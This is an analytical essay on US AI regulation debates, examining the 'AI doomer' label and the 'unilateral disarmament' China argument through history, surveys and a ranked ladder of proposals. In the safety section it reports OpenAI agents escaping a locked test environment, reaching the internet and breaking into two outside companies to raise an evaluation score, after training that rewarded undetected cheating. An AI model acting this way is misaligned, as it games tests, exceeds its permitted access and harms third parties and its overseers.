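# "AI Doomers" and "Unilateral Disarmament": Two Arguments Against AI Safety Regulation

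## What are the two framings, and what are they used to oppose?

Opponents of AI safety regulation in the United States often make two arguments. First, they accuse the people who ask for regulation of stoking fear and call them "doomers", a usually pejorative label for people who think AI may cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Second, with China in mind, they argue that a country that restrains its own AI while its rivals do not will lose power to them and gain no safety. Some call such restraint "unilateral disarmament". Opponents use both arguments against proposals ranging from disclosure rules to a halt in development, all meant to prevent severe harm from frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time.

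On June 8, 2026, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down in May as President Trump's AI and cryptocurrency "czar", combined the two framings in a television interview. Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* reports that he described the mood around AI as "almost like a moral panic" and feared that America would overreact and hand the technology to China. He put America's lead at six to nine months and thought the country could lose the race if it created an "FDA for AI", a regulator that would approve models before release, as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. But he granted that Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, was "at the level of a cyber weapon", and said he was open to evidence of a real problem.

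Sacks used neither "doomer" nor "disarmament" in those remarks. *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant*, a September 2026 opinion piece in The Dossier, uses both. It opposes a plan by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development, and says of the plan's supporters, "They want unilateral disarmament". A few lines earlier, it criticizes the plan for requiring a deal with China, so "unilateral" is an odd word for it.

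In these remarks, Sacks makes one claim about the people who warn of AI's dangers, that they exaggerate or have an agenda, and another about consequences, that restraint at home helps a rival abroad. He made both claims in September, in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. He said that political actors had an incentive to "amplify the fear" in an election season, and that China would "race ahead" if America paused all development. One could check the first claim by looking at the speakers' motives, money and past predictions. The second depends on the size of the American lead, the burden of the rule in question and the likely response of Chinese developers.

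Exaggerating the danger and having an agenda are also separate faults, though critics tend to allege them together. Only evidence about how dangerous AI is can show that someone exaggerates. A company that stands to profit from strict rules has an agenda, but it may still describe the risk correctly.

Either claim can be true while the other is false. Even if the warnings are accurate, a country that slowed down alone might lose its lead, and many of the people who give the warnings say so. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) admits that its plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI" but recommends it anyway, arguing that racing is more dangerous.

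Even if the warnings are inflated, a rule might not help China and might still be worth having. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is skeptical of talk about p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, but it still argues that governments must deal with the damage people could do with AI tools. A shrinking American lead over China also wouldn't show that regulation was the cause. In *An open letter to David Sacks*, from July 2026, the AI critic Gary Marcus agreed that China was closing the gap but denied that too much American regulation was the reason.

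The two claims still work together as rhetoric, because each makes up for a weakness in the other. The China argument alone doesn't rule out regulation, since losing part of a lead may be justified if the danger is real. Dismissing the danger shows that a rule is pointless, but a pointless rule is also fairly harmless if it has almost no downside. An opponent who establishes both claims has shown that regulation would do little good and a great deal of harm.

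### What safety advocates fear

AI safety advocates, who press for measures to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, worry most about cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on each. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and its advisory panel includes a nominee from China. It makes no policy recommendations.

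On biology, it reports that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That is weaker than showing that the models would help. The evidence on cyberattacks is more direct. Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in real operations. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a set of proposals from June 2026, reports that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser.

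Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside the control of the people responsible for it. The incident that advocates cite most happened in July 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. The Breakthrough Journal article instead attributes the episode to training that had rewarded undetected cheating, OpenAI's deliberate decision to switch off the safeguards it uses in commercial products, and a poorly secured test environment. It finds no sign that the agents had a will of their own. But the fear does not depend on their having one, because the agents still violated their instructions and broke into other firms' systems, and a more capable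 model that did the same could do more damage.

Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities grow quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Much of the dispute over "panic" is about which error is worse.

### Who is arguing

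The AI companies are divided. In the last weeks of July 2026 their leaders published competing plans, which Axios' *AI's manifesto war* describes in order. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded body, under federal oversight, to test models before release. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the chipmaker, defended open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted powerful AI spread widely, so that a handful of companies and governments would not control it. Amodei asked for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on the chips that reach China. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies then signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for tools that would allow a deliberate slowdown. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his researchers had helped shape the petition, and OpenAI also signed Huang's letter supporting open models.

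Amodei fits the two framings especially badly. Critics treat him as a leading doomer, yet in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, his essay accompanying Anthropic's proposals, he also wants democracies to stay ahead in AI and to deny advanced chips to their adversaries. He shares the worry about Chinese power but draws a different conclusion about regulation.

Venture capitalists and stock market investors both have a stake in the outcome. Sacks co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, and Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI.

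The White House has gone back and forth on AI safety. In June 2025 the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of regulation "under the guise of national security". Less than a year later, Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give the renamed body early access to their models, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts. By September 2026 Trump was again dismissing calls for stronger guardrails, according to CBS News.

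Safety groups range from research institutes to campaign organizations, and they disagree about how far to go. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, thought the July petition was "softpedaling". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi reprints his criticism and finds parts of it too harsh. The Guardrails Alliance is a political action committee that supports AI regulation. Chris Hyams, a board member and former chief executive of Indeed, responds to the China charge in a *Fortune* article, *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*. Hyams (2026) argues that the danger comes from accelerationists, people who want to develop AI as fast as possible with few restrictions.

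Other critics care mostly about harm that AI is doing now. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, a typical example, objects to data centers in communities that do not want them, layoffs, and a China "threat" that business and political leaders use to sell an unpopular program. The label "doomer" hardly applies to these critics, since their case for regulation does not depend on the risk of extinction.

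Chinese developers take little part in the American debate, but their work is often cited in it. In July 2026 Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, beat frontier American systems on several benchmarks, and Sacks promptly cited it in support of light regulation, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

### The ladder of proposals

"AI regulation" covers measures that require very different things of companies, so it helps to rank them by how much each restrains development.

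Voluntary cooperation falls below the first rung. An executive order that Trump signed on June 2, 2026 invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause that the order must not be read to authorize mandatory licensing. Sacks praised the order for that reason. In NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), he responds to the worry that it could "morph into" an FDA for AI. So at least one prominent opponent distinguishes voluntary cooperation from mandatory licensing.

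The first category is *disclosure rules*. California's SB 53, the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier models, requires their developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports. It also protects whistleblowers, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them; Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) includes among these a death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model.

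The next step up is *mandatory testing*. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill for it in September 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to join a testing program at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) on request. Anyone who released a covered system without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer could still release a model that did badly.

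*Approval before release* removes that freedom. Amodei published his proposal two days after Sacks's June interview and modeled it on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Under Anthropic's version, outside evaluators would examine large models for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and for the automation of AI research, which could amplify the others. The government could then block a release it judged too dangerous. The rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, at companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. These thresholds would exempt small firms, but the proposal would still create the kind of regulator Sacks had warned about.

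*Pacing* means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives two ways to do this: limit the computing power that companies may use, or limit their use of AI to automate AI research. The July petition's signers ask only that the US government support an international effort to build the tools for pacing, and thezvi stresses that they are not asking anyone to slow down yet. Some of them have since become more urgent. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI systems to act as intended) and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

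*A pause* is a halt to the development of more capable models, for a time or until conditions are met. The international agreement mentioned above is an example, as it would delay superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans at every cognitive task, until developers can build it safely.

| Rung | Can a developer keep training at full speed? | Can it release a model the government thinks dangerous? |
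|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Yes | Yes |
| Mandatory testing | Yes | Yes, once it has taken part |
| Approval before release | Yes | No |
| Pacing | No | Depends on other rules |
| Pause | No, development of more capable models stops | Depends on other rules |

The China argument applies only to rules that slow American developers. A pause does so by definition. A duty to report an accident within 15 days hardly affects the speed of training, however much staff time it takes, so an objection that is strong against a pause may be very weak against a reporting duty. In *AI Regulation and the China Question*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by comparison with air pollution law. He argues that nobody would have refused to pass the Clean Air Act until China passed one, because the law reduces harm at home whatever China does. Rules that protect Americans from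 AI-enabled fraud or intrusion work the same way.

Matt Reardon objected in a comment on the essay that people are mainly arguing about rules strong enough to give security against existential risks (human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects), not about whether any sensible rule exists. Rules that strong, he wrote, directly affect the race. He is right about the stricter rules. But opponents also invoke China against modest rules, and Sunstein's point holds for those.

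The damage to the American lead depends on the details of a bill as well as on where its kind of restraint sits on the ladder. ChinaTalk estimates that pacing by restricting computing power would take away a chunk of the lead, while longer safety testing before release might reduce it only a little, because Chinese labs learn from released American models and would have to wait for them too. But a badly run approval regime could still harm American developers more than a mild form of pacing.

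The charge of panic is also weaker against lighter measures such as disclosure rules. Sacks said he was open to evidence, and disclosure is a way to get some. Amodei says Anthropic backed transparency laws in 2025 for this reason, since the form of the risks was unclear and detailed rules written too early might have missed the most important ones. Someone who suspects that the companies exaggerate the risks has, if anything, more reason to want their test results made public.

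Opponents have a good reply, that advocates go on to ask for stricter rules than the ones they first supported. Anthropic supported disclosure in 2025 and asked for a power to block releases in 2026, and Amodei expects that still stricter measures may become necessary. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would direct the Department of Energy to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, with recommendations on licensing. An opponent may therefore reasonably see a disclosure law as a first step toward stricter rules. That is a reason to watch the next bill closely, but it does not show that the disclosure law would make America lose its lead. Congress or a state legislature would have to vote again before anything stricter took effect.

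## Where did "AI doomer" come from, and whom does it cover?

The word "doomer" is older than the debate over AI. In March 2008 The Globe and Mail, a Canadian newspaper, reported on internet forums whose members were waiting for peak oil, the point at which oil supplies would start to run out. Many expected society to collapse soon afterwards, and some called themselves doomers. One of them, Paul Chefurka, used his website to urge readers to eat lower on the food chain, adapt their homes and consider not having children. Their outlook was grim but not always hopeless. Chris Lisle, an Army Ranger who wrote survival advice for fellow doomers, told them to "adopt a positive attitude".

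The word came to imply resignation about ten years later. In September 2018 users of the message board 4chan began to post cartoons of "the Doomer", a man in his twenties who had given up. In 2019 the novelist Jonathan Franzen argued in The New Yorker that it was too late to avert a climate catastrophe, and the commentary on his essay brought the word to a general audience. Jem Bendell, a professor of sustainability, argued in a paper called "Deep Adaptation" that humanity had no chance of avoiding a breakdown of civilization in the near term. By March 2020 readers had downloaded the paper more than half a million times. The climate scientist Michael Mann called its "doomist framing" a kind of "crypto-denialism" that would lead to the same inaction as outright denial.

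In climate politics, people who wanted action used "doomer" against those who had given up on it. But in AI, opponents of regulation use it against people who want action, often drastic action, and the word makes them sound as if they had despaired.

### How the word spread in 2023

By late 2023 accelerationists were calling people who wanted to slow AI down "doomers" and "decels", short for decelerationists. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* says that followers of effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", use both words to dismiss critics. E/acc followers hold that faster technological progress is the only ethical choice because its benefits will far outweigh its risks. The movement's name is a play on effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists worry about AI. In October 2023 the venture capitalist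 Marc Andreessen published a manifesto in the same spirit as e/acc, which *Effective obfuscation* interprets as saying that people who hold back life-saving AI are no better than murderers.

A month later, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. Within two days, *Billionaire 'techno-optimist' Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (Lichtenberg, 2023) described the firing as the explosion of a tension between accelerationists and doomers that had existed at OpenAI from the start, while acknowledging that the public did not yet know exactly why the board had acted. Andreessen posted "E/acc!" and shared a thread that originated with Matt Parlmer, a company founder, who told "Doomer people" that they had wasted their one shot on a "ridiculous stunt". An account called Beff Jezos replied that infiltration had always been the doomers' plan and advised readers to make sure their own boards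 were friendly to e/acc. David Sacks called for Altman's return and for a new board of founders and investors.

This version of events persisted after the uncertainty about the board's reasons had ended. In January, *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) still called the firing the doomers' failed attempt to eject Altman. There were some grounds for this, since one of the directors involved, Helen Toner, was a well-connected effective altruist. But her beliefs don't show why she and the others voted to fire Altman.

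Citation Needed objects that the story also left out researchers such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who had spent years on the responsible development of AI and belong to neither camp. The supposed membership of the doomer camp was odd from the beginning, since Lichtenberg named Elon Musk, an ally of Sacks, as its leader. By September 2026 The Dossier was treating Altman, the doomers' supposed victim in 2023, as their partner in a plan to control the industry.

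### Three views under one label

People called AI doomers hold very different views. The mildest, which many people in the field share, is that an AI catastrophe is plausible enough to justify some sacrifice to prevent it. In May 2023 many leading AI scientists and the heads of several AI companies signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites a large survey of machine learning researchers in which roughly 40% gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10% chance. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026).

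Others think catastrophe is very likely but still worth trying to prevent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are the best-known examples. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the probability at 99%.

A fatalist would go further and hold that catastrophe is certain and resistance pointless. Anyone who knows the word "doomer" from climate politics would associate it with this view, but hardly anyone in the AI debate holds it. Yampolskiy comes closest. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analyzes, premise by premise, a podcast interview in which he compares permanent control of a superintelligent AI to a perpetual motion machine. But his argument is about a system that somebody has already built, so it leaves open the option of not building one.

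Because "doomer" covers all these views, an argument against one can be mistaken for an argument against another. Mother Jones' *The Trump administration's hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) quotes posts in which President Trump wrote that people who say AI will destroy the world are the same people who said it of climate change. "That HOAX never worked out for them," he added, "and now they're on to the next one." Whether or not he is right about climate change, a failed prediction counts against someone who was sure of it. Hubinger's estimate is compatible with an almost 90% chance that humanity survives the decade, so ten years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence against it. Since nobody can test such a modest claim by waiting, the case for or against it has to come from experiments and incidents.

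Advocates can also exploit the confusion between believing that extinction is possible and believing that it is nearly certain. An advocate who wants to halt AI because of the second belief gets only limited support from experts who hold the first, however many of them sign a statement.

The label also doesn't distinguish what people expect from what they want done, and two people with the same forecast can disagree about whether to build the technology. Hubinger made his estimate in reply to Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger agreed with him about the danger but stayed at Anthropic. Samuel Marks, another researcher there, explained that AI developers continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe they are racing against less responsible rivals.

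### What the experts disagree about

Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated nine statements, including one that catastrophic risks from AI are "generally overstated", and said how well they knew various technical terms. Their answers formed two clusters. Respondents in one see AI as a controllable tool. They think future systems will have no goals of their own and that people can switch them off if they misbehave. Those in the other see AI as an uncontrollable agent, likely to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

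These clusters do not separate doomers from everyone else. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought such risks overstated, so at least roughly a fifth agreed with both. Most of the safety researchers in the sample favored building AI that surpasses the best human scientists "eventually, but not soon", rather than stopping AI forever.

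Respondents who knew AI safety terms tended to worry more. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that much skepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than disagreeing with its premises.

The data don't support a claim that strong, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, which would produce the same pattern. The link is also weak in places. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals will pursue common subgoals such as self-preservation, had a correlation of only −0.23 with the belief that the risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The most worried respondents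 also knew slightly less about practical machine learning, which a skeptic could cite to support the opposite conclusion. Field also had people read one of several short passages, which ranged from a leading researcher's warning to a news article that avoided the subject of extinction, and their opinions barely changed.

The survey is also small. About one in ten of those invited responded, and people interested in safety may have been more willing to respond. At most about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of them came from the fellowship program that funded the work.

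Koçak and colleagues studied public speech instead, using transcripts of the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. They had language models extract each guest's conclusions about AI risk and the premises behind them. The models sorted the premises into five kinds: present facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions, and values. They then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for premises that contradicted each other. A contradiction counted as a "root" if it would remain even after the speakers settled their other differences.

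For existential risk, this meant 9,182 pairs of arguments. Claims about cause and effect made up 29% of the premises but 40% of the root disagreements, and forecasts made up 11% of the premises but 26% of the root disagreements. Claims about present facts made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the root disagreements, and claims about values made up 17% of the premises but only 11% of the root disagreements.

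Comparing Yampolskiy with Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the fears are overblown, helps explain the percentages. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do now. LeCun expects capabilities to grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and good AI systems to contain the damage from bad ones. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves, and failures that leave no second chance.

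Koçak and colleagues used language models to read the speakers' arguments. In three quarters of cases, the models had to supply at least one premise that the speaker had left unsaid, so the analysis could have missed a value judgment. Two human coders checked the results for thirty speakers. Koçak and colleagues also cite an earlier project in which opposing experts debated for months. That project also traced the experts' differences mainly to forecasts and causal models. I trust the finding for people like LeCun and Yampolskiy, but it may not hold for the politicians and lobbyists who fight over bills, because their beliefs about markets and state power also matter.

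### Should anyone use the word?

AI safety advocates who dislike the term "doomer" mainly object that it names a type of person, which is a poor description if the disagreement is mostly about forecasts. Someone who says that catastrophe is likely can withdraw the claim when the evidence changes, but calling that person a doomer assigns them to a side. People tend to share the beliefs of those around them, so the sides are easy to identify, and arguments between them start to resemble arguments about religion. The label also makes it easier to dismiss what someone says without considering it. Koçak and colleagues similarly worry that disagreements now rooted in forecasts may harden into conflicts of identity and value.

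Some people doubt that the word itself does much harm. Social media rewards tribal quarrels whatever the tribes are called, so a politer term might change very little.

Landau-Taylor makes the best case for keeping the term. He describes a coalition whose members believe that superintelligence is possible, that it would be all but omnipotent by human standards and hostile by default, and that current methods are a major step toward it. They also share donors and a strategy, which is to persuade governments to slow AI down. Some critics call this network the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Landau-Taylor objects to the strategy, arguing that the coalition's warnings inspired the founding of OpenAI and other leading labs, and that a government convinced of AI's power will develop it for the military. Because he is criticizing what a group has done, rather than a probability estimate, he needs a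 name for the group.

I think he is right about that. But the group he describes is much narrower than the one the label usually covers. He excludes people who worry about misinformation or algorithmic bias, unions that want to protect jobs, and people who simply dislike machine-made "slop". I doubt that even this narrower group shares a common strategy, since he counts the family that runs Anthropic among the coalition's successes but also reports that leading doomers have spoken out against the AI labs since 2022.

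The coalition has tried several names. According to Landau-Taylor, its members first called their cause "AI safety", but people worried about lesser risks than extinction adopted the term too. The same thing happened with "AI alignment". Yudkowsky then proposed "AI notkilleveryoneism", which other groups were unlikely to adopt, but few people wanted to use it. Some have accepted "doomer" for lack of a better term. "AI pessimist" sounds more neutral, but it would also describe Gebru and Bender, who harshly criticize predictions of doom.

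Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed names based on p(doom) instead. People below 2% would be "risk fractionalists", those from 2% to 20% "wary", those from 20% to 80% "alarmed", and anyone higher "grim". He suggested separate terms for views on whether and when to build the technology, to distinguish forecasts from policy positions. The scheme has not caught on.

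In September 2026 the Trump administration began to favor another name for its opponents, "effective altruists." *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that effective altruism had become a target of senior administration figures, and *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes online memes that cast effective altruists as the enemy. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites critics who see the campaign as a distraction from the public's growing concern about AI. The movement did choose this name for itself, but it is a poor name for supporters of AI regulation as a whole because, as Citation Needed pointed out years earlier, the vast majority of people who care about responsible AI development are not effective altruists.

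Opponents of regulation get labels too. Field cites "accelerationist", alongside "doomer", as name-calling. It has a firmer basis than "doomer", since Andreessen and others have proudly posted "e/acc", but it misdescribes someone who opposes one bill and would accept another. "AI risk denier" is harsher. Yampolskiy titled a 2021 paper "AI Risk Denialism", which clearly echoes climate denial. Trump made the same comparison in reverse.

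### Amodei as critic and target

Dario Amodei has spent more than a year rejecting the label while applying it to others. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reported that some people in Silicon Valley saw him as a control-oriented "doomer" who wanted to slow AI progress and shut out competitors. He told the outlet that being called a doomer who wanted to slow development made him "very angry", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure*. He felt he understood what technology could do because his father had died of a disease a few years before researchers found a cure. In the same interview, he dismissed "doomers" who claim to prove logically that nobody can make AI safe, calling their arguments "gobbledegook".

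Amodei returned to the subject in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where his first rule for discussing AI risk is "Avoid doomerism". By doomerism he means both the belief that doom is inevitable, which he calls false and self-fulfilling, and, more generally, thinking about the risks "in a quasi-religious way". He complains that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices rose to the top, used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction, and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thinks a backlash was bound to follow.

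Later in the essay, Amodei disputes an argument that he attributes to many doomers. In this argument, an AI model trained on a great variety of tasks learns to seek power in general, because power helps with almost all of them, and a capable enough model will eventually take it from humans. Amodei replies that this mistakes a vague argument about incentives for "definitive proof". He adds that real models do not single-mindedly pursue one goal, but pick up a range of humanlike personalities from their training text. He then accepts what he calls a more moderate pessimism, in which models behave unpredictably and some of their strange behavior turns out to be persistent and destructive.

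Amodei's reply works against anyone who claims to have a proof. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 80% can agree that the argument proves nothing and keep the estimate. The point about personalities makes the simple story of power-seeking less likely, but Amodei says in a footnote that the story's other weak assumptions should also make people worry more about behavior nobody has anticipated.

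In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a long reply to Dario Amodei's essay, Zvi accuses Amodei of using "doomerism" as a slur and of failing to engage with the arguments of people more worried than he is. Zvi finds it strange for the head of a company named Anthropic to call doomerism "quasi-religious" in an essay that opens with a scene from Carl Sagan's *Contact*. Zvi concedes that the worried side made mistakes, including the 2023 open letter that called for a pause, but he blames the backlash mainly on a coordinated effort by economic and political interests.

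Amodei soon faced the charge himself. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said that Amodei's warnings had fed a public backlash, particularly against data centers. Amodei answered that he had talked about benefits and risks in roughly equal measure, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026). In September Amodei complained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic is accused of "doomerism" for its warnings and its support for regulation. Later that month, Curi and Caputo's *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (2026) reported that the president's allies were casting him as the face of doomerism.

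By his own definition he is not a doomer, since he thinks the odds of overcoming the risks are good. But the September essay also calls for slower AI development, and in 2025 he had been very angry when people said he wanted that. He says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies. "Doomer" now describes him correctly if it means anyone who wants to slow AI down, but not if it means a fatalist.

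## What does the "unilateral disarmament" argument say, and what must be true for it to hold?

In the nuclear debate, people openly supported "unilateral disarmament" as a policy. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, which began in Britain in 1958, wanted the country to give up its nuclear weapons whether or not anyone else did. The Labour Party's conference voted for this in 1960 and reversed the decision a year later. Supporters hoped that Britain's example would influence other countries. The Labour politician Aneurin Bevan had already made the main objection in 1957, when he said the policy would send a British foreign secretary "naked into the conference chamber". He worried that a country that had given up its weapons would have nothing to bargain with when it asked others to give up theirs.

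In the United States, "unilateral disarmament" was mostly an accusation, often made against proposals that were not unilateral. For example, the nuclear freeze movement of the early 1980s asked both superpowers to stop building nuclear weapons, with verification. President Reagan argued in 1983 that a freeze would reward the Soviet Union for its buildup and leave it little reason to negotiate.

Technology companies later made a similar argument about China. On April 10, 2018, an Associated Press photographer took a picture of the notes that Mark Zuckerberg had brought to a congressional hearing. They included an answer to use if a senator asked about breaking up Facebook: "break up strengthens Chinese companies". AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023), a critical history of this argument, traces it through several later disputes. In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating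 officer, said that Chinese companies "are not going to be broken up". In 2021 a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper arguing that House antitrust bills threatened national security. One of its complaints was that a bill would restrict mergers by American companies but not by their foreign rivals. Twelve former defense officials then signed a similar letter, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organizations funded by or linked to large technology companies.

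President Biden rejected the argument in a July 2021 executive order, stating that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home. Around the same time, the Chinese government began enforcing antitrust law more strictly against Alibaba and Tencent, which made it harder to claim that only American companies faced scrutiny.

### The argument reaches AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months. A Senate Armed Services subcommittee discussed the letter on April 19. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, said the greater risk was "taking a pause while our competitors leap ahead of us in this field" (Gorrell, 2023, *Even The Politicians Thought the Open Letter Made No Sense*).

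All three witnesses at the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) agreed with him. Shyam Sankar of Palantir, a defense software company, asked what would be different "in five months and 29 days", apart from "ceding the advantage to the adversary". Josh Lospinoso of Shift5, which works on the cybersecurity of weapons systems, expected adversaries to carry on.

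Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a research organization that does much of its work for the US military, doubted that anyone could enforce an international pause, and he did not see how democracies would use one. But he also wanted guardrails, and he thought that adopting them first would help America win allies. Gorrell adds that Matheny repeatedly asked for a licensing regime for large models. Later in the hearing, Matheny volunteered that the "strongest argument for a pause" was that American labs needed to improve their cybersecurity before adversaries stole their models.

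Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the argument repeatedly in 2026. In June he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On September 8, when several AI researchers were asking for a slowdown, he said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios). At the same event he said, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this" (The Straits Times, *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*).

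The Washington Free Beacon's 2026 article *The Perils of Pausing AI* ends, "Unilateral disarmament does not work, especially for a country already under attack." The article attacks two proposals: a treaty with China and other powers, modeled on the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, and a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would ban building more AI computing power in the United States, along with related exports. The phrase "unilateral disarmament" does not fit the treaty, which is multilateral. It fits the bill fairly well, although the export ban is meant to restrain other countries too.

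### Four premises

Applied to any particular rule, the argument needs four premises:

1. The rival will not restrain itself.
2. The rule slows the home side.
3. The slowdown is large relative to the lead.
4. Losing the lead is worse than the harm the rule prevents.

Bessent states the first and fourth premises. He was talking about a pause, so he could take the second for granted, and whether the third holds depends on how long the pause lasts. Someone who uses his words against a reporting duty or a safety test still has to argue for the second and third.

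The first premise can mean that China is unwilling to stop now, that it would not stop even if America did, or that it would sign an agreement and then break it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a defense think tank, makes the last claim. It argues that China has a history of taking the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding their obligations, so shared AI rules would mostly bind the United States. If so, a treaty would be unilateral in practice, because only one side would keep it. But this is an argument about verification, and it would fail against a treaty that let each side check the other's compliance.

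The fourth premise compares two harms, and each has to be weighted by how much the rule changes its probability. Suppose a rule lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point and raises the chance of losing the lead by five. It is then worth having only if the catastrophe would be more than five times as bad as losing the lead. If it raises the chance of losing the lead by only a tenth of a point, it is worth having even if the catastrophe would be only a fifth as bad as losing the lead. So even someone who thinks losing to China would be terrible can support a rule that hardly slows anyone down.

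Some officials assert the fourth premise outright. Lawfare quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying of military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Vice President Vance has warned that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Neither remark includes a reason to think that the worst outcome of losing is more likely than the worst outcome of hurrying.

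A large lead could also be dangerous. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that a country expecting its rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack first. They see reasons to doubt this would happen, since both countries have nuclear weapons and most policymakers would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But anyone who believes the winner of the race will dominate the world has to expect the loser to believe it too.

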